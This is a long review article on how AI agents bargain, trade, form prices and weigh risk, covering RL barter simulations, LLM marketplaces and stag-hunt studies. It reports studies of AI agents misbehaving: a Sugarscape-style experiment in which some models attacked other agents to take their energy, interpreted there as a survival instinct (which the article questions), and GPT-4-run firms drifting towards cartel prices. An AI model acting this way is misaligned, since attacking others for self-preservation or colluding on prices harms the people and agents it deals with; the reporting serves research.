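Liang and Xu's agents could always find a deal that was good for both, and got nothing without one, so they should always have agreed. Whether they refused bad terms is therefore more informative than how often they made deals. They were instructed to reject any contract that would lose them money, but in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest.

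Nearly all of these deals involved two older models that do not reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. In 79% of cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The buyer's check is harder because it has to estimate revenue from uncertain demand, while the seller only has to compare the payment with its costs. This suggests that arithmetic was a large part of the problem, though a failure to follow the instruction would produce the same result.

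Agents sometimes make bargaining errors even when the arithmetic is easy. In the experiments reported in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), agents negotiated over real consumer products, and some overspent. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that usually costs about $1,000. The buyer's agent bargained the price down to $900 and accepted, even though that was $400 over budget.

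Stronger models seem to have largely stopped accepting clear losses, but they still settle for worse deals than they could get. In *E-Commerce Bench*, accepting a supplier's opening price scores 0.50 on a measure of how much of the bargaining range the agent keeps. The best of 18 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.81, and none reached the supplier's lowest acceptable price.

### Why the outcomes differ from the theory

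Rubinstein's model correctly predicts which way outcomes shift when patience changes, but it is much less accurate about how quickly agents agree and exactly how they split the surplus. Language models usually capture most of the available surplus.

Liang and Xu describe the errors in the shares as a pull towards equal division. This is plausible because human text contains many arguments for splitting things equally, but an agent that gave too little weight to the discount factors would produce the same pattern, since its share would change too little in both directions. A pull towards equality also doesn't explain why Qwen3-Max gave the buyer 91% on average across all the conditions. Liang and Xu also argue against blaming the training that makes models helpful. If that training had one common effect on bargaining, the companies' models should lean the same way, and they don't.

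Unequal outside options would help to separate these explanations. In the example with outside options of 20 and 0, an agent that favours equal shares would propose 50 to 50, while Nash's solution is 60 to 40. Neither split involves a discount factor. Liang and Xu set both outside options to zero, which makes the two splits the same.

Some departures from equilibrium may not be mistakes, because an equilibrium demand is the best choice only if the partner also plays the equilibrium. In Rubinstein's model, an impatient buyer should accept 6% from a very patient seller. But a seller that expects a language model to refuse such a lopsided offer does better by asking for less.

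One way to correct the models is to calculate their offers with a formula. The agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) calculates its offers with Rubinstein's equation and uses a language model only to write the accompanying messages. A solver like this should prevent arithmetic errors, and a separate check could block any contract that loses money. But the solver will still demand too much from a partner that doesn't bargain as the equation assumes, unless it also learns what that partner will accept.

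## How barter, prices and markets arise

When only two agents bargain, they can split the surplus in many ways. With more buyers and sellers, an agent that dislikes one offer can trade with somebody else, which limits what anyone can demand. If most exchanges end up at about the same ratio, that ratio is a price, even without money. If agents usually trade three apples for two bananas, the price of an apple is two thirds of a banana.

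Economic models normally assume that traders already know how to trade. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reinforcement learners could discover trading on their own. In a simulated world called Fruit Market, ten agents at a time harvest, swap and eat fruit for 1,000 time steps. Each agent has its own network and learns only from its own rewards.

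### From different tastes to a price

Half of the agents are apple farmers. They can harvest two apples as soon as they reach a ripe apple tree, but at a banana tree they have only a 5% chance of success per step. Eating a banana earns them 8 points, and eating an apple earns 1. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. A trade goes like this:

1. An apple farmer harvests some apples and doesn't eat them all.
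2. It picks one of 18 possible offers, such as "2 apples for 1 banana". Other agents within four tiles can see the offer.
3. If a banana farmer within four tiles is making a compatible offer, the program matches the two. When several partners are available, the most generous offers have priority.
4. The program swaps the fruit and cancels both offers.
5. Each agent eats the fruit it prefers. The reward makes the whole sequence more likely next time, from harvesting to making the offer.

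An agent can easily get stuck before the second step. Once it learns that eating apples earns a reward, it tends to eat every apple it picks and has none left to trade.

Given their tastes, both farmers can gain from trade over a wide range of prices. Let *p* be the number of bananas paid for an apple. An apple farmer gets 8*p* points from selling an apple and 1 from eating it, so it gains at any price above 1/8. A banana farmer gives up bananas worth *p* points to get an apple worth 8, so it gains at any price below 8. The offers allow prices from 1/3 to 3, all of which leave both sides better off than eating their own fruit.

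Competition narrows the range, helped by the matching rule. If most agents swap two apples for two bananas, a seller that offers three apples for two bananas gets a partner before its rivals do. At first it still gives up only two apples, because the program exchanges the smallest amounts that satisfy both sides and buyers are still asking for two. But once enough sellers offer three, a buyer that asks for three will get them.

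When apple and banana trees were equally common, the most frequent exchange went from one-for-one to two-for-two, then briefly to three apples for two bananas, and finally to three-for-three, a price of one apple per banana. When apple trees were twice as common as banana trees, the agents settled on three apples for two bananas.

### Responses to supply and demand

Johanson and colleagues varied the number of trees from a fifth to five times the usual number, and trained a new population for each setting. Apples became cheaper when they were plentiful and more expensive when they were scarce. When bananas were scarce, agents gave fewer of them for an apple, and apple farmers harvested less. These results are consistent with textbook economics, but the agents were not directly rewarded for producing them and could have traded one-for-one in every setting.

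The agents responded less predictably to changes in taste. Raising the banana farmers' reward for an apple from 8 to 40 changed neither the price nor the harvest, although the researchers had expected these agents to outbid each other. This may be partly because a banana farmer that valued an apple at 8 already gained from paying three bananas, the highest possible price, so the extra reward made no new offer worthwhile. When the researchers made apples five times as rewarding for everyone, the price rose but production hardly did, and apple farmers ate many of their own apples.

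In another experiment, the map had an apple-rich region, a mixed region in the middle and a banana-rich region. The table shows the approximate price of an apple, in bananas, with different barriers between them:

| Barrier | Apple-rich region | Middle | Banana-rich region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin walls, which agents can trade across but not cross | 0.67 | 1 (very few trades) | 1.5 |
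| Thick walls, which also block trade | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |

The prices behind thick walls are the most extreme that the offers allow, so the gap might have been wider if agents had had more offers to choose from. Opening the borders raised the group's total reward but left some agents worse off. Banana farmers in the apple-rich region, for example, did best behind thick walls, where they had little competition.

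### Agents that became merchants

With thin walls, the agents in the middle could trade with both of the other regions. At first they sold only what they had grown. When the researchers removed three quarters of the trees in the middle, some of these agents began to buy fruit at one border and sell it at the other. An apple farmer could sell two apples for three bananas on the banana-rich side, then use one of the bananas to buy three apples on the apple-rich side, which left it with one more apple than it started with and two bananas to eat.

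Two of the four apple farmers in the middle became merchants, getting more than half of their apples by buying them. A third farmer did so only late in training, and the fourth never did. The first two sold about 95 and 103 apples per episode, compared with 66 for the fourth, which only harvested. Agents from the middle still earned 54% of their previous reward with a quarter of the trees.

This is the most interesting behaviour in the study, because agents could profit from it only after others had created a price difference by trading. But it appeared in just five of the eight agents in the middle, and only when they couldn't grow enough fruit to sell.

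### How much the rules supplied

Much of the exchange was built into Fruit Market. The program found partners, favoured generous offers and swapped the fruit in a single step, so an agent could not take a partner's fruit without giving its own. The designers also fixed each agent's skills and tastes, because they had found that similar agents learn much more easily to gather both foods for themselves than to specialise and trade. The agents still had to discover that offers were useful, decide what to ask for, and find places where others would accept.

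The researchers changed several of these choices to find out which ones trading depended on:

- **Hunger.** Agents lose a point per step if they haven't eaten for 30 steps, and this penalty plays a critical role in the emergence of trade. Perhaps it gives them a reason to pick fruit they don't much like. An apple farmer at a banana tree has about a one in five chance of waiting more than 30 steps, so it needs some apples too, and can then try trading them.
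- **The cost of moving.** Each tile normally costs 0.25 points. Without a cost, agents would have little reason to harvest less when prices fall. But at 1 point per tile, they hardly traded at all unless the researchers added a stall that always bought and sold at a fixed price.
- **The learning algorithm.** Agents with an algorithm only a few years older mostly got the worst possible rewards.
- **The trading rule.** Agents did not learn to trade rationally under simpler or more flexible rules, including one that let them drop fruit or give it away.

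Trade did survive one demanding change. Agents still learned to trade when they had to stand next to each other, although they took longer.

Fruit Market is therefore much better evidence about how prices arise than about how exchange begins. Once exchange is easy, independent learners can find prices that reflect scarcity.

### Exchange beside a campfire

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) removes the trading rule. Its four agents have identical skills and tastes. Two patches of fruit grow on one side of the map and two patches of greens on the other, and a day is just long enough to empty one patch. At night, agents lose up to 10 points per step unless they stay near a campfire in the middle. They therefore arrive at the fire each evening with only one kind of food.

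At each step, an agent automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it carries. It earns 1 point if it eats both foods, but only 0.1 if it eats just one. Five units of fruit therefore earn 5 points over 50 steps, while 2.5 units of each food earn 25 points over 25 steps. Agents can drop half a unit of food on the ground or pick up what is there, but they have no way to make an offer or guarantee that they will get anything in return.

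After about 10,000 rounds of training, the agents had learned to gather food by day and wait at the fire by night. For roughly another 45,000 rounds, they exchanged nothing. Then they began to swap food, and eventually they formed two pairs. In each pair, both partners dropped half a unit of food, changed places, picked up each other's food, and went back to do it again. Each pair exchanged about 1.5 units of each food per night, compared with an ideal of 2.5.

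The small portions probably helped exchange develop. An agent that gives away half a unit of fruit loses about 0.5 points, because its supply runs out five steps sooner and each step is worth 0.1. Receiving half a unit of greens gains it about 4.5 points, because five of its remaining steps are then worth 1 instead of 0.1. Dropping food therefore raises an agent's expected score if it makes the partner more than about 11 percentage points more likely to drop some in return. An agent that takes the greens and gives nothing back saves 0.5 points now, but may lose a gain of 4 at every later swap. Garbus and Pollack likewise identify reciprocity as the main thing that sustains exchange.

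The agents learned to avoid being cheated by their partners, but they didn't always stop another agent from taking the food while it lay on the ground. The researchers also observed behaviour like what biologists call tolerated theft, in which an animal with plenty of food lets a hungrier one take some because the food isn't worth defending. The agents may not have been tolerating the theft, though, since they had no way to fight or punish a thief.

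### Why the gathering place mattered

Dropping food and responding to it are each useless without the other. Montes-Gonzalez's silent robots had the same problem with pinging and listening. The campfire kept agents close together for long periods with nothing better to do, so accidental drops had many chances to get a useful response. When Garbus and Pollack weakened the pressure to gather, reciprocal exchange didn't emerge.

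This is good evidence that gathering mattered in that environment, but it doesn't fully explain why dropping food worked there and failed in Fruit Market, where agents given drop actions learned not to give anything away. The foods at the campfire were also worth more in combination, and agents ate slowly and automatically, so they had a chance to swap food before they had eaten it all. The campfire agents never developed prices as the fruit traders did. Each drop was the same size, and four agents in two fixed pairs have little competition.

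### Markets between people's agents

Language-model agents can trade without thousands of rounds of practice, but to trade for people they have to find out what those people want. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and then the agents posted items and haggled without further human input. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

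With no matching program like the one in Fruit Market, the agents had to notice suitable items, make offers and agree on a price in ordinary language. Competition could still raise a price. In one run, an agent listed a laboratory-grown ruby for $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. In another, an agent using a different model listed the same ruby for $40 and agreed to $35 after a buyer bargained.

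That difference fits a wider pattern. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same participants, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. Participants hardly noticed, and rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

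Asking an agent to negotiate aggressively made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the higher prices that sellers who did so had requested in their interviews. But with only 69 people in the market, the analysis could easily have missed a small effect.

Anthropic's follow-up in September 2026, Project Swap, measured how well the agents knew the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each ranking with the agent's. The agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as the people they represented, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

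Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, which seems fair, but many of the books could still be unwanted. The researchers found that missing information about the participants limited the market more than poor trading did. They also reran each office's trading dozens of times with other models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more than the instructions, as in Project Deal.

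A market can only satisfy the preferences that its agents act on. The fruit traders got their preferences from their rewards, while the book traders had to infer someone else's from a few minutes of conversation. In Project Deal, one agent judged its owner's taste very well but didn't know what he owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Both projects took place among colleagues at a company testing its own models, and Project Deal's market wasn't especially competitive. They show that agents can run a friendly market but provide less evidence about markets where sellers try to exploit a buyer's agent.

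### A town whose prices stayed put

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, studied a continuously running market by putting 100 language-model agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. The agents could work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and those that owned a business could change its prices and wages. The program recorded every payment, so the researchers could trace exactly where money went.

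They compared two-week runs with tourists arriving at different rates. Between the lowest and highest rates, a twelvefold difference, the results were:

| Measure | Highest rate compared with lowest |
|---|---|
| Business revenue | 4.62 times as much |
| Number of businesses with any sales | 1.50 times as many |
| Revenue per business with sales | 3.07 times as much |
| Wages | 1.03 times as much (not a significant difference) |

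Agents changed the price of only about 0.3% of menu items, or around 12 items per run, whether tourists were few or many. Wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue because businesses kept the extra money.

Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had 96.7% of the extra money 13 days later. People typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, according to the studies the paper cites.

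The figure for menu prices probably makes the agents look more passive than they were. Only some of the 100 agents owned a business, so if each owner had just one, at least 635 of the 735 businesses with menus had no agent who could change their prices. But even the owners rarely tried to change prices, as agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 tool calls.

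### Why the fruit traders' prices moved

Part of the answer may be that Fruit Market had no default price. An agent needed an offer to trade, and each exchange cancelled that offer, so the agent had to keep choosing prices. In the town, every menu started with prices on it, so an owner that did nothing still made sales, and made more when tourists arrived. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were partly fixed by design.

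Each fruit trader also had about 800 million training steps to improve its offers, whereas the town's agents kept the same underlying model throughout. Removing the town agents' memory, which could have helped them adapt, made no detectable difference to any outcome. Replacing the main model, a version of Qwen, with another changed every measured outcome, so other models might reprice more often.

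Language models can adjust prices when pricing is their main task. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by GPT-4 let their prices drift above the level that full competition would produce, and came close to cartel prices once they could communicate. The owners in the town had 18 other kinds of action to choose from, and their customers paid whatever price was on the menu.

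The comparison is a little unfair to the town. Johanson and colleagues trained a new population for each setting and never changed the number of trees for a trained one, so their results show that learners can find a suitable price, but not that they can react quickly when conditions change. A fairer test would double the number of apple trees after training had stopped. A test in the town could start with blank menus and require each owner to set prices every morning. If prices then followed demand, the default prices would explain much of why they hadn't before.

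### Designed and spontaneous economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed them (intentional) or they emerged spontaneously, and by how separate they are from the human economy (permeable or impermeable). Fruit Market is intentional and impermeable, since its fruit exists only in the simulation. Project Deal was also intentional, but it was permeable because real goods, including snowboards and rubies, changed hands.

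An intentional economy can still have emergent prices or trading habits, so it helps to separate what the designers supplied from what the agents worked out:

| Market | From the designers | From the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit Market | Skills, tastes, possible offers, matching and a safe swap | Prices, places to trade, reselling |
| Campfire | A reason to gather, and ways to drop and pick up food | The swap itself, and the choice of partners |
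| Project Deal | Interviews, budgets, a place to trade, and a promise to honour the deals | Which items to trade, with whom, and at what price |
| Town | Businesses, opening prices, tourists | Work, purchases, and a few price changes |

None of these is a spontaneous economy in Tomašev and colleagues' sense, although the campfire comes closest to spontaneous exchange. They expect agents outside the laboratory to form one as more of them deal with each other, and they expect it to be large and highly permeable. Its problems could then spread to people who never chose to take part. Tomašev and colleagues discuss designing markets in advance, for example by using auctions to allocate resources fairly.

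Rules about defaults, matching and theft would matter in a spontaneous economy too, but they might come from whatever software the agents happened to use. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes across platforms. A buyer whose agent overpaid on another company's platform might then have nowhere to complain.

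## How agents weigh risk against reward

When Garbus and Pollack's agents dropped food by the campfire, they risked getting nothing in return because another agent could choose not to reciprocate. An animal that feeds near a predator faces a risk from its environment. The two kinds of risk differ because partners learn. Doubting that a mushroom is safe doesn't affect whether it is poisonous, but an agent that stops cooperating because it doubts its partner gives that partner a reason to stop too.

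### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is the standard model of risk from a partner's choice. Two agents can catch a stag only if both hunt it, but either can gather a smaller meal alone. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Partner hunts | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent plays safe | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner hunts with probability *p*, hunting earns 4*p* on average and playing safe earns 3. Hunting is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.75.

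Both agents hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. Joint hunting is payoff-dominant, meaning that both agents earn more there than in the other equilibrium. Joint safety is risk-dominant, because playing safe has the higher expected payoff when the partner is equally likely to hunt or play safe. At those odds (*p* = 0.5), hunting earns an average of only 2.

### Why learners drift to the safe option

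Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe agents that act on a belief about their partner and update it after each round. If both think the probability that the other will hunt is above 0.75, both hunt and become more confident. If both beliefs are below 0.75, both play safe and become more pessimistic. When starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both are above the threshold in 1/16 of cases and both are below it in 9/16.

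The other 6/16 depend on the learning rule. Suppose two policy-gradient learners hunt with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Each changes its own probability in proportion to what it would gain by hunting:

change in θ₁ ∝ 4θ₂ − 3  change in θ₂ ∝ 4θ₁ − 3.

If the probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.5, the first falls at a rate of 1 while the second rises at a rate of 0.6, so the first agent gives up on hunting before the second is convinced. Adding the two equations shows that the pair ends up hunting only if θ₁ + θ₂ starts above 1.5, which is true of one eighth of evenly spread starting points.

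Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an upper limit on the chance that policy-gradient learners find the better equilibrium. For the payoffs in the table, the limit is 7/16. They also trained agents on stag hunts in which a lone hunter lost between 5 and 100 points. As this loss grows, the limit falls from about 27% to 2%, and the agents rarely learned to hunt the stag.

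Agreement to hunt is also fragile in a population that keeps making mistakes. In the example, if everyone hunts, playing safe becomes the better choice once just over a quarter of the agents switch by mistake at the same time, but if everyone plays safe, more than three quarters must switch before hunting becomes better. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites a 1993 result by Kandori and others that persistent small shocks can lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, which in this example is playing safe.

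An agent's attitude to risk also affects which option it chooses. In a stag hunt described in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the more risk-averse learners settled on the safe option and got team returns near 20, while the less risk-averse ones hunted and got near 60. But when a partner began to act erratically, the hunters' returns dropped sharply and the cautious agents' hardly changed. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) instead examines training that favours risk, and calculates that it lowers the threshold for hunting from 0.70 to 0.58 in a game with slightly different payoffs.

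### Sharing in the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied agents that care about their partner's reward as well as their own. Agent *i* learns from

*Uᵢ* = (1 − α)*Rᵢ* + α*Rⱼ*,

where *R* is an agent's own payoff and α is the weight on the partner's. In the example, this changes the threshold from 0.75 to 0.75(1 − α). An agent that weights both payoffs equally should hunt if its partner does so with a probability above 0.375. It has less to fear from hunting alone, because it also values the 3 points that its partner gets by playing safe. It also has less reason to desert a hunter.

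For the simple gradient learners, the effect on where pairs end up is large:

| Agents that weight both payoffs equally | Pairs that end up hunting |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12.5% |
| One | 38% |
| Both | 72% |

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's own two-player simulations, which used different payoffs and a different form of policy, making one agent care about its partner helped almost as much as making both care. A developer who controls only one agent might therefore do this for purely selfish reasons.

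Larger groups were harder to influence. With five agents in a star-shaped network, changing only the central one made joint hunting much more likely, but when all five were connected to each other, changing a single agent had little effect. In another five-agent game, effort reduced an agent's reward, and the agent that made the least effort determined how well the project did. The agents coordinated poorly in this game even when all five gave weight to each other's rewards.

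The effect of one caring agent also depended on the game. In a grid game where a stag chased the nearest agent, one caring agent made little difference. Early in training, the agent being chased usually met the stag alone, so it learned to keep away. In another game, agents could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until picking it earned both agents 2. One caring agent helped there because agents moving at random often came across mature plants and discovered the benefit of waiting.

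Reward sharing can also backfire. In a prisoner's dilemma, a partner can exploit an agent that values its partner's reward. If the partner can't learn to hunt, the agent does better by being selfish.

### Training under randomised rewards

Tang and colleagues tried to get agents past the bad starting points by changing the game during training. Their method works like this:

1. Draw several random versions of the rewards.
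2. Train a new pair of agents on each version.
3. Test all the pairs in the original game and keep the best one.
4. Train that pair further on the original rewards.

In some random versions of a stag hunt, hunting alone does an agent no harm, so agents easily learn to hunt. When they return to the original game, neither has a reason to stop, because joint hunting is an equilibrium there too. Tang and colleagues proved that with *N* random versions, the chance of finding joint hunting is at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, which is over 99% for ten versions.

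They also tested the method on Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can trap prey together, but the larger one may then eat its partner. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, agents trained with this method scored 8.9, while those trained with two other methods scored 3.3 and 3.2. The best pair came from training without a reward for eating the partner. After further training on the original rewards, this pair hunted together and took turns letting each other eat part of their mass.

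These results come from only three runs per method, and the method requires control over both agents' rewards. The different strategies it produces may be more useful, as training partners for an agent that has to deal with strangers. In the game Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues trained one agent against partners with several of these strategies, and it learned to judge the risk from its partner's behaviour. It made about 21 joint catches and ate 3 apples per episode with a new partner that preferred to hunt together, but made fewer than 3 joint catches and ate nearly 14 apples with one that only ate apples.

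### Announcing a choice

Agents can also reduce the uncertainty by saying what they intend to do. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four language-model agents each broadcast one non-binding word before choosing between stag and hare. A stag hunter gets 10 if all four hunt the stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always gets 3. Hunting the stag is therefore better on average if the chance that all three others join is above 30%. If they choose independently, each has to be about 67% likely to join, so a word that raises this from 60% to 70% changes the best choice from hare to stag.

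Such messages are cheap talk, but a hare hunter in this game has no reason to lie because it gets 3 whatever the others do. Agents would have more reason to distrust the messages in the stag hunts that Tang and colleagues used. A hare hunter in those games got 3 if its partner went after the stag but only 1 if the partner also chose hare, so it would gain by falsely promising to hunt stag.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) concludes from a similar four-player game that messages help language models cooperate. Its prompt for the game without messages told agents to consider the risk of failed coordination and predict what the others would do, so the agents didn't have to notice that risk themselves. *Be Careful Who You Trust* cautions that the theory doesn't establish that language models update their beliefs the way it assumes.

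### Attacks and joint hunting

In the stag hunt, an agent abandons its partner only out of fear that the partner won't cooperate. In other games, it may also do so out of greed, because exploiting a cooperator earns it more than cooperating does. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied both motives with pairs of independent learners in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

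In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Hitting an opponent earns no points directly. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if removals lasted longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, agents had no reason to attack. With longer removals, the attacker gains more and the removed agent loses more, so the extra firing could come from greed, fear or both.

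In the game Wolfpack, two AI agents play wolves chasing a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing either the group reward or the distance made the wolves hunt together more. Some found each other before setting off, while others found the prey first and waited beside it for their partner. The stated reason for the larger reward is that two wolves can better protect a carcass from scavengers. But a lone wolf in the game gets a smaller fixed reward, so it never risks losing its catch.

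The agents' behaviour also depended on what was easy to learn. Larger neural networks led to more attacks in Gathering but more joint hunting in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving opponent and coordinating a hunt are complicated, while picking apples and hunting alone are simple. An agent with a small network may therefore choose the peaceful option in Gathering and the selfish option in Wolfpack without having compared the risks.

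### The collapse of a shared resource

An agent that leaves an apple to help the stock recover risks seeing another agent take it. Pérolat and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, let twelve independent learners harvest apples that stopped growing back once the stock was gone. A single learner on its own found a sustainable way to harvest. The group went through three phases:

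1. For about 900 episodes, agents were poor at finding apples, so the stock stayed healthy and the group collected plenty. They learned not to use a beam that could remove others for 25 steps, since it brought them no benefit.
2. They then became so efficient that the stock ran out before the middle of each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.
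3. From about episode 1,500, agents discovered that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. With fewer agents harvesting at any time, the stock recovered, and the group's total slightly exceeded its original level.

The recovery depended on conflict rather than on agents learning to trust each other. When the researchers disabled the beam, the group harvested much less sustainably. When only one agent had a beam, it defended a small territory, kept the apple stock there healthy and collected more apples than the others, which depleted most of the remaining area.

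Late in training, an agent did better with an attacking policy than with a peaceful one, whatever the others did. But the group would have collected the most with five attackers and seven peaceful agents. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's best choice led to a worse outcome for the group. Maps with walls let the first agent to defend a region take most of the reward for a long time, so a healthy stock did not mean that everyone benefited.

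### Foraging near predators

Danger from the environment poses a different problem, because an agent can't learn from its own death. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) addressed this with simulated animals whose rewards evolve. Each newborn learns to move from scratch but inherits weights that determine how rewarding it finds food, movement, and the sight of prey or predators. A negative weight on seeing predators functions as fear, because the animal learns to avoid them before one catches it.

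Fear often evolved, but in two of the five main runs the prey instead evolved to find the sight of predators rewarding, along with a strong attraction to each other. Both strategies appeared in one of the other runs, where one family line stayed in larger groups while another spread out and turned away more sharply from predators. The fearful line eventually outnumbered the other. When the researchers gave predators larger mouths, which made them better hunters, prey evolved more fear and more attraction to each other.

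Grouping can protect an animal even if it doesn't care about its neighbours. *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals* describes W. D. Hamilton's "selfish herd" idea, in which an animal's danger grows with the area around it that is closer to it than to any other animal. Moving into a crowd makes that area smaller. Groups may also notice predators sooner, which leaves each member more time to feed. In *Exploring the evolution of a trade-off between vigilance and foraging*, Olson, Haley and colleagues (2015) studied this idea with evolving digital prey. An animal that relies on its neighbours to keep watch while it feeds takes the risk that they aren't watching.

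Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with stationary pits that drained 10 units of energy from an animal, about as much as many prey carried. Fear of the pits didn't evolve. The researchers infer that active hunting was important, but the pits, unlike the predators, neither moved nor killed outright. Testing a moving hazard that only injures would help separate these explanations.

Learners with fixed rewards can also adapt to danger if training penalises it. In *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM* (2022), prey trained with a predator learned to avoid it while foraging, whereas prey trained without one learned only to forage.

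### Partners who share the danger

A partner can change how much environmental risk an agent accepts. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents chose among nine places to forage. Places further forward had more food but a higher chance of capture, which the agents had to learn from experience. The agents foraged alone for 120 trials, then in pairs for 60. In the paired trials, each agent chose a place, and both went to the midpoint between their choices. All agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, but their prompts described them as cautious, neutral or bold.

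| Foragers | Average place | Trials ending in capture | Reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, alone | 3.1 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Bold, alone | 7.2 | 58% | 14.7 |
| One cautious and one bold | 5.9 | 42% | 15.9 |
| Two bold | 7.1 | 56% | 15.7 |

A mixed pair would have foraged at about 5.1 if neither agent had changed its usual choice. Across all pairs, the cautious partner moved forward more than the bold one moved back. People did the reverse in the same task. The mixed pairs earned about as much as two bold agents, with fewer captures.

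The agents converged even though the midpoint rule rewards exaggeration. An agent that wants the pair to forage at 5 and expects its partner to choose 7 should choose 3. People adjusted their choices in response to their partner's latest move, but the agents did not detectably do so. The agents seem to have accommodated a partner's general preference without trading concessions. The experiment used only one model, and the personas may have made its agents more predictable than people.

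### Scarce energy and lethal zones

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that compete for resources. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1. Agents can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or attack other agents and take their energy.

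In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and nothing to collect. In another, the prompt told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, either by a safe route or through poison. The table shows how often agents attacked, and how often they followed the treasure instruction:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed instruction, safe route | Followed instruction, poison |
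|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as evidence of survival instincts learned from human text. They did not give the agents a survival goal, but the wording of their prompt implied that survival mattered: agents without energy "die", agents could "attack and kill" others to get energy, and anyone who stepped on poison would "die soon". Each agent's status also listed its age as "steps survived". They got similar results with milder words for attacking, but the other hints remained.

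The experiment also appears to have had few trials. The paper doesn't give the number, but the percentages and the spread of the results fit six per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when told it was a game. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

If the models had a general survival instinct, the ones that attacked should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and always entered the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually avoided the poison. Avoiding the poison may also have been a sensible way to reach the treasure. The three models that always entered it advanced only about 7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so they probably died before getting there. The experiment shows that descriptions of danger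 can change what these older models do, but it is weak evidence that they value their own survival.

### Taking a risk for the group

Agents sometimes accept risks that mainly benefit others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the group, including some that believed they were already disqualified.

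To compare possible explanations, let *q* be an agent's chance of succeeding at its own task if it refuses the risk, and *r* the probability that taking the risk ruins that chance. If success is worth 1, the risk costs the agent *rq* on average. Let *G* be the total value of the information to the others, α the weight the agent gives to their success, and *c* the cost of resisting pressure from them. The agent should accept if

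α*G* + *c* > *rq*.

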